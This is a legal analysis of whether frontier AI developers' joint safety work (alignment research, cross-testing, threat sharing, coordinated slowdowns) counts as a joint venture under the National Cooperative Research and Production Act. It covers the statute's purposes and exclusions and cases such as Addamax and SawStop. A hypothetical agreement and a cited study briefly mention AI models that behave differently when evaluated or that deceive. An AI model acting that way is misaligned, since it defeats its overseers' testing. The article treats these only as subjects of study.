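# Whether Frontier AI Safety Work Counts as a Joint Venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act

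## The Act and its definition of a joint venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (the NCRPA, or the Act) is a United States statute that gives milder antitrust treatment to businesses, including competitors, that work together on research or production. Congress passed it in 1984 and widened it in 1993 and 2004. It is in sections 4301 to 4306 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. Most of its benefits apply only to cooperation that meets the definition of a "joint venture" in section 4301. Other cooperation between firms generally stays under ordinary antitrust law.

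Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete fiercely, but some also want to cooperate on safety. By autumn 2026 this had become a political dispute. AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued that existing law already leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. How much of that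 room the NCRPA provides depends on what the companies do together.

### Why rivals hesitate to cooperate

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the oldest federal antitrust law, outlaws every "contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Taken literally, those words would forbid many ordinary business agreements, but the Supreme Court long ago limited them to unreasonable restraints, as the FTC explains in its overview of the antitrust laws. Courts now use two main methods to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

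Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning a court condemns them without asking about their effects or the reasons behind them. These include price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds agreements to restrict output, which courts ordinarily treat the same way. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. A defendant can win under the rule of reason, but doing so can take a long time and a lot of money because the inquiry depends on the facts of each case.

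The penalties explain much of the caution. A criminal violation of the Sherman Act can bring a corporation a fine of $100 million, sometimes more, and an individual up to ten years in prison, though prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for clear and intentional violations. Private lawsuits are a more common risk. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), anyone whose business or property is harmed by an antitrust violation can recover "threefold the damages", plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee.

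It is less clear whether the danger is real for safety work. Felstead thinks that most safety collaboration would probably survive a rule-of-reason inquiry, but that the uncertainty itself deters it. Anthropic asked for official guidance in 2024. Instead, that December, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on competitor collaboration. They were working on new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

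### What a qualifying venture gets

The Act changes the legal test, the damages and the rules on legal fees.

A court may not hold a qualifying venture illegal per se. Section 4302 of the U.S. Code, *Rule of reason standard* (2024), applies this rule to the conduct of any person "making or performing a contract to carry out a joint venture". The court must judge that conduct by its reasonableness, considering all the factors that affect competition in the relevant markets, including research markets. The same standard applies to lawsuits under state antitrust laws similar to the federal ones.

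Damages drop from triple to actual only if the venture notifies the government. Any party may file a notification with the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of the written agreement that forms the venture, giving the parties' identities and the venture's nature and objectives. The Justice Department then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If the customer with the $10 million loss later wins a claim over conduct within the scope of the notification, it collects $10 million plus interest and legal costs. The venture has 90 days to report any change in membership. A venture that produces something must also meet special conditions in section 4306 to get the lower damages.

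The Act lets a winning defendant recover its legal fees, but only if the claim, or the plaintiff's conduct of the lawsuit, was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith" (15 U.S.C. § 4304). A winning plaintiff still recovers its own. The Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* explains that this provision and the rule of reason apply automatically. A venture that never files a notification therefore loses only the limit on damages.

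A qualifying venture is not immune from antitrust law. A court can still find that it harms competition more than it helps, and the agencies can still investigate and sue. Filing a notification also does not mean that the agencies have approved the venture. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (U.S. Congress, 1993) bars both sides of an antitrust case from using the agencies' handling of a notification as evidence on the merits.

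### The seven listed purposes

Section 4301(a)(6) of the U.S. Code defines a joint venture as a "group of activities", and it expressly includes attempting to make, making or performing a contract. The term therefore describes things that firms do. Two companies can have a joint venture in this sense without creating a third company, issuing shares or appointing a board. The activities must involve "two or more persons", and corporations count as persons. And they must be "for the purpose of" at least one item on a list that runs from (A) to (G). Two makers of batteries can illustrate all seven:

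- **(A)** Theoretical analysis, experimentation, or the systematic study of phenomena or observable facts. The two firms measure how battery cells age in hot weather.
- **(B)** Developing or testing basic engineering techniques. They work out a better way to seal a cell and try it on the bench.
- **(C)** Carrying scientific or technical findings into practical application "for experimental and demonstration purposes", which includes making and testing experimental models, prototypes, equipment, materials and processes. They build a prototype battery pack around a new chemistry.
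- **(D)** Producing a product, process or service. They run a factory together and make cells in it.
- **(E)** Testing in connection with production "by such venture". They test the cells that come off their joint production line.
- **(F)** Collecting, exchanging and analysing research or production information. They pool their records of past battery fires and look for common causes.
- **(G)** Any combination of (A) to (F). They study heat damage, build a prototype that resists it, and share the data.

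To support these purposes, the partners may also set up and run facilities, keep the work confidential and proprietary, apply for patents, and license the results. The definition does not use the word "safety."

### The eight exclusions

Section 4301(b) takes eight activities back out. The numbers below are those of the statute, and the battery makers again provide the examples.

1. **Commercial information.** Competitors exchange information about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution that the venture does not reasonably require for its purpose. Comparing quotes for a shared test rig would be fine; comparing wholesale prices would not.
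2. **Marketing and supply.** The parties make an agreement, or do anything else, "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" a party's marketing, distribution or provision of any product, process or service. A promise to keep a new cell off the market until a joint study ends is an example. There are exceptions for distributing the venture's own output among its parties and for licensing or transferring intellectual property developed through the venture. (Ventures with written agreements from before June 10, 1993 have an older exception, for marketing such property.)
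3. **Outside inventions and outside research.** The parties restrict or require the sale, licensing or sharing of things that did not come from the venture, or restrict or require a party's participation in other research and development. One firm promises, say, to shut down its own heat study. The exclusion does not apply where the restriction is reasonably required to stop someone misappropriating the venture's results or the proprietary information that a party put into it.
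4. **Market allocation.** Competitors divide a market, with one firm taking car batteries and the other taking phones. This exclusion has no exceptions.
5. **Outside production information.** Competitors exchange information about production other than the venture's own, and the venture does not reasonably require it for its purpose. Monthly output figures from each firm's separate factories would usually fit this description.
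6. **Outside production.** The parties make an agreement, or do anything else, "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" production other than the venture's own. A promise by each firm to make fewer cells in its separate factories is the obvious case. Here too the text has no exception for what a venture needs.
7. **Existing factories.** The venture uses existing facilities for its production, unless that use involves a new product or technology. The two firms cannot simply move last year's cell into one firm's old plant.
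8. **Other outside activities.** The parties restrict or require a party's participation in any other activity, alone or with others, where the venture's purpose does not reasonably require it. A rule against joining an unrelated trade association would be one instance. This is a catch-all for restrictions that (2), (3) and (6) do not already deal with.

### How the wording changed

Congress passed the original law because companies feared treble damages. According to Wright's 1986 law journal comment, *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, lawmakers worried that American companies were losing ground to foreign rivals, above all Japanese ones, whose governments allowed or even organised joint research. An assistant secretary of commerce testified that no major company's lawyer would let its chief executive risk treble damages and criminal sanctions on a pooled research programme.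 The House and Senate judiciary committees considered ten bills in eighteen months. The House passed its version by 417 votes to 0, and the Senate passed its own by 97 to 0.

The sponsors insisted that they were clarifying antitrust law, not revising it. Representative Carlos Moorhead told the House that the legislation's overriding purpose was to help American companies compete abroad, and that every provision should be interpreted accordingly. That purpose is quite different from AI safety, although a court would start with the Act's text rather than a floor speech.

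The definition was narrower in the U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1984), which covered only a "joint research and development venture". Purposes (A), (B) and (C) read exactly as they do today, including the reference to "models" in (C). Purpose (D) was the exchange of research information and (E) was any combination of the purposes, so in commentary from the 1980s those two letters refer to different purposes than they do now. The second of the Act's three exclusions kept out nearly every agreement that involved the parties' production or marketing, with an exception for proprietary information, such as patents, developed through the venture. The Act could therefore cover two firms' joint work to invent a product, but not a factory they then built to make it.

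The *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* changed that. They struck "research and development" from the defined term, inserted production and related testing as the new (D) and (E), and moved the old (D) and (E) to (F) and (G). They also added "or production" to the description of the information that firms may exchange. In an accompanying finding, Congress wrote that businesses "may have" mistakenly seen antitrust law as an obstacle to cooperation that helps competition.

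When Congress extended the Act to joint production in 1993, the old second exclusion no longer worked because it would have ruled joint production out. Congress rewrote it to cover marketing, distribution and provision, and created a separate exclusion, now (6), for production outside the venture. It added exclusions (4), (5), (7) and (8) at the same time. Although (6) has been a separate exclusion only since 1993, agreements to limit what each member makes on its own account have been outside the definition from the beginning.

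The 2004 amendments extended the Act's benefits to standards development organizations, which write voluntary technical standards through an open process. Congress wrote separate definitions and exclusions for them and did not change the definition of a joint venture.

### The kinds of safety cooperation at issue

Frontier developers cooperate, or could cooperate, on safety in six main ways. In joint alignment research, scientists from rival companies study together how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. In cross-testing, each company runs evaluations (repeatable tests of a model's capability or behaviour) on another company's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Companies can also work through a consortium such as MLCommons to build shared safety benchmarks, which are common tests that make developers' results comparable. In threat sharing, companies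 tell each other about vulnerabilities and dangerous uses, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, agreed to do in 2025.

The other two forms affect each company's business more. Under a common release policy, rivals would agree on the conditions a model must meet before any of them releases it. In a coordinated slowdown, they would agree to slow or pause the development of more capable models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of contributors in November whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

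## How the definition is applied: purpose, contract and exclusions

Courts have interpreted very little of the definition, so applying it to AI safety requires reasoning mainly from the wording. Most disputes would concern the phrase "for the purpose of", the word "contract", and the exceptions that Congress wrote into only some of the exclusions.

### Purpose

The seven listed purposes are all kinds of work. The list does not include reasons for doing the work, such as profit or public safety, so the definition applies in the same way whether two companies run a joint experiment because they fear a catastrophe or because they want a better product.

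A good motive therefore cannot qualify an activity that is not on the list. Felstead gives the example of rival labs that promise not to undercut each other on price so that each can keep paying for safety research. Their motive is safety, but they have agreed to fix prices.

The definition does not require a joint venture to aim at making American companies more competitive. An opponent might reply that Congress wanted to help those companies compete, not to make products safer, and the 1993 statement of purpose, which the U.S. Code reprints, would support that. The statement is not part of the definition, though. A judge might use it to interpret an unclear word, but it would be a weak ground for rejecting a plain case of joint experimentation.

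Motive does matter if the research is a front. Suppose two companies announce a joint study only to hide a plan to shut out a competitor. Their activities were then never really "for the purpose of" study, and a plaintiff would look for internal emails to prove it. Mixed motives are less of a problem, because the definition does not require a listed purpose to be the only one. (A bill introduced in July 2026 is stricter: it would protect only companies that act for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing certain AI risks.)

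A safety motive may not help much later in the case either. Under section 4302, a court considers the factors "affecting competition". A product's safety can be one of them because companies compete on quality, but a benefit to the public at large is harder to count. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that public safety justifications for coordinated delays "do not fare well" even under the rule of reason.

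### Contract

The definition covers any "group of activities", and making or performing a contract is just one example. Section 4302 protects only a person's conduct "in making or performing a contract to carry out a joint venture", so some cooperation can meet the definition without being protected. For example, if two researchers at rival companies share findings about a security flaw by phone, without promising each other anything, they are exchanging research information, which is purpose (F), but they are not performing a contract.

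The word "contract" seems deliberate. When Congress added standards development organizations to section 4302 in 2004, it protected them "while engaged in a standards development activity" without mentioning a contract, but it kept the word in the neighbouring paragraph on joint ventures.

A smaller gap is that the definition includes "attempting to make" a contract, but section 4302 does not. If two developers' talks fail before they sign a contract, they could argue that negotiating is part of "making" one, but their opponent would point to the omission.

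Because the Sherman Act is not limited to contracts, the requirement also means that competitors can be sued over an understanding too loose to be the "contract" that section 4302 protects.

Felstead and Just Security differ on how much the contract requirement matters. Felstead reads the definition as broad enough for many forms of safety research, and as likely to cover labs that jointly design and test red-teaming methods (deliberately provoking a model to find harmful behaviour) or exchange technical benchmarks of a model's robustness, though the contract requirement "may impose some limitations". Just Security is more pessimistic. It argues that AI research moves so fast that formal contracts "will often not be helpful or appropriate", and so the Act's notification process "will generally not be available".

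These views are partly compatible, since Felstead mainly discusses the type of work and Just Security the paperwork. Both views hold when a researcher finds a dangerous flaw and wants to warn a competitor, because the warning is the right type of activity but no contract covers it.

Just Security's conclusion is still too broad, because companies can sign a contract before they know what the emergency will be. A short standing agreement could let two developers' safety staff exchange findings about weaknesses and test fixes together, and each later phone call would then be part of performing that contract. Section 4302 does not require the contract to be long, or even written, although companies do need a written agreement to file a notification.

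The notification can also be general. When a group of saw makers planned joint research on preventing injuries, the Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2003) described their subject as technology "including skin sensing systems, blade braking systems, and/or blade guarding systems". The broad wording left them free to find out which of these worked. The benchmark consortium MLCommons has used the same procedure for AI.

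Notification also does not delay the work. Just Security discusses it alongside FTC advisory opinions and Justice Department business reviews, which often take months because the agency has to respond. A venture that files a notification needs no response, so it can start work immediately and file afterwards. Waiting to file carries one risk, because the limit on damages applies only to claims filed after the notification takes effect. A plaintiff who sues before then can still seek triple damages.

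Just Security's argument is stronger for companies that have no agreement with anyone. SpaceXAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and neither do startups and smaller developers. Each would first need its own lawyers to approve a contract. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame the lack of cooperation on their in-house counsel's antitrust worries. Even a standing agreement helps only if a company's lawyers believe that the definition covers the work.

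An informal exchange of technical findings does not become illegal because it lacks a contract, and courts ordinarily judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. Without a contract, however, the researchers have no statutory guarantee of that treatment, and their companies lose the chance to limit damages.

### Exclusions that bend and exclusions that do not

Some exclusions give way when the venture has a good enough need for the conduct. Others apply however great the need.

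| Exclusion | What keeps the conduct inside the definition |
|---|---|
| (1) Commercial information | The venture reasonably requires the information for its purpose |
| (5) Outside production information | The venture reasonably requires the information for its purpose |
| (8) Other outside activities | The venture's purpose reasonably requires the restriction |
| (3) Outside inventions and outside research | The restriction is reasonably required to prevent misappropriation of the venture's results or a party's proprietary information |
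| (7) Existing factories | The production involves a new product or technology |
| (2) Marketing and supply | Only the specific exceptions for sharing the venture's output among its parties and for licensing or transferring its intellectual property |
| (4) Market allocation | Nothing |
| (6) Outside production | Nothing, though the venture's own production is not affected |

Two AI developers that rent a computing cluster for a joint experiment can compare what the cluster costs because they have to split the bill, but they don't need to compare what they charge customers. The "reasonably required" standard is looser than "indispensable" and stricter than "useful", but no court seems to have defined it more precisely. A careful company would write down at the start why the experiment needs each type of information.

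The exception in (3) applies only to measures that prevent misappropriation. Suppose each developer promises to spend a fifth of its computing power on its own safety research. The promise would "require participation" in other research and development without preventing misappropriation, so it probably falls outside the definition, just as a promise to do less safety research would. This result is strange, but it follows from the words "restrict or require".

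A safety argument does not help with exclusions (2), (4) or (6), because they lack the words "reasonably required", which Congress put in four of the eight exclusions. Congress rewrote or added nearly all of the list in 1993, so the difference is unlikely to be an oversight. The lenient catch-all in (8) also suggests that the difference was deliberate. It begins "except as provided in paragraphs (2), (3), and (6)", so a company cannot avoid (2) or (6) by calling an excluded promise an "other activity" and showing that the venture needed it.

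The most troublesome words in (2) and (6) are "otherwise involving". Read literally, they cover a battery maker that lends its partner a commercial cell for a joint heat study, because the loan is conduct "involving" the "provision" of a product by a party. The exception for distribution among the parties does not apply, since the venture did not make the cell. A court would have good reason to reject this reading. Purpose (C) expressly covers the testing of equipment and materials, and firms could do little testing together if they could not give each other anything to test. "Restricting" and "requiring" also suggest that Congress was concerned with control over a party's business. A plaintiff could still argue for the literal reading, and it is the main source of doubt about whether several kinds of safety work are covered.

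### Agreements with one bad clause

Suppose two frontier developers sign an agreement with three clauses:

1. Their scientists will spend six months testing together whether the companies' models behave differently during evaluations, and will share the results.
2. Each company will tell the other how it trained the models under study and when it plans to launch its next one.
3. Neither company will launch a new model until the study ends.

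The study in clause 1 is experimentation and the exchange of research information, purposes (A) and (F). Taken by itself, it plainly qualifies.

Clause 2 covers two kinds of information that have to be analyzed separately. If training a model counts as production, how a company trained its models is information about production outside the venture, and exclusion (5) applies unless the study reasonably requires it. The study probably does require it, because the scientists could hardly explain why two models behave differently without knowing how the companies made them. The launch dates concern marketing or distribution, and exclusion (1) applies to them because the scientists can test today's models without them.

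Clause 3 restricts each company's "provision" of a product, so exclusion (2) puts it outside the definition. This would be true even if the companies proved that pausing new launches would make the study far better, because exclusion (2) has no exception for need.

Clause 3 should not disqualify clause 1. A joint venture is a "group of activities", and the definition "does not include any activity specified in subsection (b)". The natural reading is that an exclusion removes only the excluded activity and leaves the rest of the group. The exclusions refer to "such venture" and to its parties, which makes sense only if a venture remains once the excluded activity is removed.

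A plaintiff could answer that section 4302 protects a "contract to carry out a joint venture", and that a contract containing clause 3 is also a contract to do something else. That argument goes too far, because a large research programme would then lose its protection over a single stray promise about marketing. A better argument would be that clause 3 was the real purpose of the deal and the study was a cover for it. If the evidence supported that, clause 1 would fail too, because it would lack a listed purpose.

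Suppose the companies filed a notification, and a customer later proves that the delay illegally cost it $10 million. The customer can collect $30 million, because the limit on damages covers only the joint venture and clause 3 is not part of it. If the customer proved the same loss from the study itself, it would collect $10 million. Exclusion from the definition does not make clause 3 illegal. The clause is subject to ordinary antitrust law, under which the companies can still argue for the rule of reason.

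### What the courts have decided

There is almost no case law on the Act. Dougherty (1999), in *Antitrust Advantages to Joint Ventures under the National Cooperative Research and Production*, searched for decisions that applied the Act or its 1984 predecessor and found none, though seven mentioned it in passing. Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists six related decisions beside the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, two of them decided after Dougherty's search. Either list may be incomplete, but together they contain only nine decisions, from 1987 to 2020.

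Dougherty saw that lawyers avoid a law that courts have not tested, which keeps courts from getting the cases they need to test it. But Dougherty also pointed out that a statute is safer to rely on than a new judicial doctrine, because a court cannot as easily decide that the statute was meant for different facts.

The decisions that come closest concern the Open Software Foundation, a non-profit that eight computer manufacturers, including IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital, set up in 1988. They registered it under the 1984 Act, and it began assembling a shared operating system from other companies' components. Addamax, a small maker of security software, lost the bidding to supply one of them and sued, claiming that the foundation was a buyers' cartel that forced down the price of technology. It also challenged the foundation's use of the Act. According to Tech Monitor, Addamax called the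 foundation at best an "advertising agency" for products that others had mostly developed.

That argument was about whether the venture did real research. A ruling on it would be very useful now, but the District of Massachusetts did not need to make one in *Addamax Corp. v. Open Software Foundation, Inc* (1995). The judge saw minutes of a Hewlett-Packard "Beat Sun" meeting and found substantial evidence that the founders wanted to combat two competitors, Sun and AT&T. He still refused to treat the venture as per se illegal, because joint purchasing often saves money and the effects of a common standard on such a complex industry were very hard to predict. He applied the rule of reason on the basis of ordinary case law, and warned that conspirators cannot gain immunity by "labelling their agreement a 'joint venture'". On appeal in 1998, the First Circuit remarked in a footnote, which Dougherty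 quotes, that the foundation's registered status had "no direct importance for the issues before us".

The outcome is encouraging for AI developers, whose industry is at least as complex, but it also shows how little section 4302 may add. Most of the research it protects would be judged under the rule of reason anyway, and the definition excludes much of the conduct that courts condemn outright, such as dividing markets or restricting output. Ordinary antitrust law has nothing like the limit on damages, however. That limit depends on a notification, so the dispute over contracts matters more than it would seem from the case law on the rule of reason.

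### Two earlier safety collaborations

Rivals have worked together on safety before, and twice ended up in court over it.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*. The companies had cooperated on pollution control since the 1950s and shared the resulting patents without royalties. According to the government, they had also agreed not to compete in this field and to install new devices only on dates they all accepted. The defendants settled that autumn with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. It barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls and restricted their exchange of unpublished technical information.

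Today's Act would cover only part of that arrangement. The joint research would fit purposes (A) to (C), and the parties could license the resulting patents. The agreement on installation dates would fall outside the Act because it restricted what each company built and sold on its own account. This would be true even if the carmakers sincerely thought the devices needed more work.

The second case is about table saws. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented a system that detects when the blade touches a person, then stops and retracts it. His company, SawStop, offered licences to the big manufacturers, and several were interested, but all had ended talks by June 2002. SawStop alleged that the manufacturers had agreed not to adopt the system when they met in October 2001 at the annual meeting of their trade association, the Power Tool Institute. If one company sold a safer saw, injured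 customers of the others could argue in court that a safer design was possible.

In October 2003 several of the manufacturers formed a joint venture to develop their own technology for avoiding blade injuries, and they did file notice of it under the Act. The notice of December 1, 2003 names Black & Decker, Bosch, Ryobi and others. They planned to share confidential information and intellectual property, and to license the results to the public for a non-discriminatory fee based on development costs. A notice in the Federal Register (2006) covers a separate four-member venture on blade guards.

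SawStop called the 2003 venture a "smokescreen" meant to fend off federal safety regulators. The Fourth Circuit, in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), recorded the allegation that the venture had produced nothing. But JLC's *Cutting Edge*, an article in a building trade magazine, credited the companies' blade-guard venture with safer guards that were easier to use.

The 2015 decision let SawStop pursue its boycott claim against some of the manufacturers. The judges dismissed the claims that the industry had corrupted safety standards, for lack of facts pointing to a conspiracy. They did not analyse the Act's definition, but it is easy to apply. Research on blade safety fits the listed purposes. A pact to refuse SawStop's licence would restrict the licensing of an invention from outside the venture, which exclusion (3) covers, and a pact not to build the system into the manufacturers'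 own saws would fall under exclusion (6). AI developers face a similar risk. They can study safeguards together, but an agreement that none of them will adopt an outsider's safeguard falls outside the Act's protection.

### What a notification proves

SawStop lost, and the notification was part of the reason. An antitrust plaintiff normally has four years to sue. SawStop sued in 2014 and argued that the manufacturers had hidden their boycott until a former Ryobi engineer testified about it in 2010. But SawStop's vice president had read the 2003 notice when it came out. In *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018), the Fourth Circuit held that SawStop knew enough to sue by December 2003 at the latest, so the deadline had passed by 2007. The court did not decide whether there had been a boycott.

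The notice gave the manufacturers a defence that the Act does not mention, but they got no credit for filing it. The Fourth Circuit read it as showing that they "were working together—i.e., colluding" to compete with SawStop's invention. A developer that files a notice for a safety venture should expect competitors and their lawyers to read it the same way. For competitors who think the venture has harmed them, the notice may also start the four years they have to sue.

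A notification is very weak evidence that a venture meets the definition, because the parties write the description themselves. The 2003 notice states only that the saw makers filed to invoke the limit on damages "under specified circumstances". If someone sues, a court decides whether those circumstances exist. The limit covers conduct within the scope of a notification "for a joint venture", so companies that notify a market-sharing pact do not gain its protection.

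### The agencies' inquiry

Official guidance could fill some of the gap that the courts have left. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC sought public comments on replacing the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in 2024. Just Security reports that several respondents, including the research organization RAND and the Mercatus Center's Alden Abbott, urged the agencies to address cooperation on AI security. When its article appeared in the summer of 2026, the agencies had issued no guidance on the subject.

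The same two agencies have moved faster before. In April 2014 they said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. In a similar statement on AI, the agencies could tell developers which safety work they regard as ordinary research and how they read phrases such as "otherwise involving". The statement would not bind private plaintiffs or states, and only Congress can add an exception for safety to exclusions (2), (4) and (6).

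## Joint alignment research

Developers can do alignment research together without waiting for such a statement, because most of that research fits the first two listed purposes. The contract terms raise harder questions, especially a duty to hand over techniques that a company already owns.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is an international fund that pays outside researchers to work on alignment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, launched it in July 2025 and leads it. The institute's *The Alignment Project* lists sixteen backers. Four are technology companies: OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete directly, and Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The others are the institute, its Canadian and Australian counterparts, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt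 Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures. Google is not a backer, but the institute names a Google DeepMind researcher, Sydney Levine, among the fund's advisers.

The fund began with about £15 million. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, bringing the total to over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and awarded grants to the first 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Applications have since closed, and the institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

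Recipients of Alignment Project funding own the intellectual property they develop with it. In return, the Project gets a worldwide, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The funders decide any limits on publication case by case. Recipients can also get free computing, and companies that apply may receive venture capital in exchange for shares.

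The backers do not have to agree on which projects deserve funding. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each backer to score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's $7.5 million grant would not influence the existing selection process.

### Research by rivals' own staff

Rivals' scientists also work together directly. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three smaller organisations published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a study of methods for tracing how a language model arrives at its output. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, described how the groups arranged the work and mentioned no contract. Anthropic had already released its tools as open source and spent a lot of time helping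 other groups use them. For one part of the study, four teams divided up the work of building and comparing eleven kinds of transcoders, which are simplified substitutes for part of a model that make its calculations easier to follow. The groups then released both software and trained transcoders for anyone to use.

Sometimes the joint work is only a paper. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) proposes a research agenda for AI that helps people flourish. Seven of its sixteen authors list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, one lists OpenAI and one lists Anthropic. Most of the rest work at universities.

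### What purpose (A) covers

Purpose (A) is "theoretical analysis, experimentation, or systematic study of phenomena or observable facts". It is broad enough to cover nearly everything alignment researchers do before they build something.

Three of the Alignment Project's grants illustrate the range of work it funds. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are working with colleagues on the rules and incentives around AI systems, including how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences. This counts as theoretical analysis even though it is economics, because the words "of a scientific or technical nature" appear in purpose (C) and not in (A). Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing whether a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, makes the outcome more predictable, which is experimentation. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer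 scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This project goes beyond study, so it must also fall under purpose (B) or (C), and purpose (G) allows the combination.

A plaintiff might object that "phenomena" means natural phenomena, and that a language model is a manufactured product. In the circuits study, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argue that understanding AI models resembles biology more than engineering, because nobody deliberately programmed the mechanisms inside them. A court would not need to accept this comparison, because the definition also covers "observable facts", not only those about nature, and a model's behavior in a test is an observable fact.

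### When an engineering technique is "basic"

Purpose (B) covers "the development or testing of basic engineering techniques". The word "basic" makes it narrower than (A), but the Act does not define the word. It could describe how general a technique is or how far it is from the market.

If "basic" means general, a technique such as welding stays basic however widely companies use it. Many safety training methods are also general. In Constitutional AI, as Laukkonen and colleagues describe it, a model criticises its own outputs against written principles, and the results become training data. A developer could apply this to almost any language model. In research that Anthropic published in August 2026, AI agents looked for ways to reduce failures such as deception, and their best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

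The other reading is that "basic" has the same meaning as in "basic research", which is work done long before there is a product. The order of the list gives this reading some support, since purpose (B) comes between scientific study and practical application "for experimental and demonstration purposes". In 1984 the Act also did not cover production. Wright summarised the original law as covering ventures that conduct "basic research", among other things. Wright also records that the definition was one of the main issues House and Senate negotiators had to settle, so a court may be reluctant to treat the word as meaningless.

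"Basic" in (B) is better read as describing the techniques, since the phrase "basic engineering techniques" does not limit when the partners may develop or test them. The Act has also covered joint production since 1993, so it would be odd to exclude a general technique because it had become useful. A training method that makes many kinds of models safer is therefore still "basic" when it is ready for commercial use. It is doubtful whether (B) covers the last stage of fitting the method to one company's next model, such as choosing the exact mix of training data for its release, because by then the companies are working on a particular product.

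The word "basic" will seldom decide a case, because experiments that test whether a method works also count as "experimentation" under (A), which does not contain that word. Developers could also use purpose (D) to jointly produce a finished safety tool, such as a filter that detects dangerous requests, and exclusion (2) would let them distribute it among themselves. A promise by each developer to build the tool into its own models is different, because it controls what they make and sell outside the venture.

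### Funding, doing and co-authoring

Joint alignment research under a contract clearly qualifies as a joint venture. With a contract, the circuits study would fit purposes (A) and (F), and probably (B). The teams' division of work would not trigger an exclusion. Splitting eleven designs among four teams does not divide a market, and it restricts nobody's other research unless a team promises not to work on the others' designs in its own laboratory.

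Joint funding is slightly less direct because the funders leave the research to others. But the definition requires activities "for the purpose of" research and does not require the parties to run the experiments themselves. An agreement between two developers to pay for a set of alignment experiments plainly qualifies when they contribute cash, though contributions of computing are more complicated.

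The contract requirement can still be a problem, as the Alignment Project shows. The AI Security Institute describes its grants as "typically distinct from both an unrestricted gift and a contract", though an American court would probably care more about the obligations than the label. Recipients sign a funding agreement with deliverables and reporting duties, and they license their results to the Project. But that agreement is between the recipient and one or more funders, and the application documents describe no contract between OpenAI and Anthropic. If a customer sued the two companies for cooperating, each would want to cite an agreement covering its own part in the fund. A short contract between them would remove the doubt.

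Companies that fund dozens of independent teams and leave the results with those teams may see little need for the Act's protection, because they are not obviously restraining competition. The Act also applies only to American antitrust law, so it would not settle every legal question about a British fund.

Co-authoring without a contract plainly qualifies under purpose (A), but it lacks the protections that depend on a contract. This hardly matters for a paper like *Positive Alignment*, which made its ideas available to everyone, including competitors. It is hard to imagine who could claim $10 million in damages from it. The protections matter more when co-authors exchange unpublished results for months before publication, and their employers would do well to sign an agreement before the work begins.

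### Computing power, ownership and confidentiality

Alignment experiments can need a lot of computing power. Felstead suggests that sharing it would help smaller labs and stop companies from neglecting safety work when resources are short. The definition allows for "the establishment and operation of facilities", so two developers can build or rent a cluster for their joint experiments. They can also use one that a partner already owns, because exclusion (7), which concerns existing facilities, applies only to production.

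It is less clear whether the Act covers computing contributed by a partner that sells it. Amazon Web Services provides computing to the Alignment Project, and a literal reading of "otherwise involving" in exclusion (2) would cover free cloud credits, as it would the battery maker's loan of a cell. The clause on facilities gives a court another reason to reject that reading, since Congress can hardly have meant to let partners operate a laboratory but not supply it. Still, the text supports both readings, so a cautious venture could buy its computing from a non-member.

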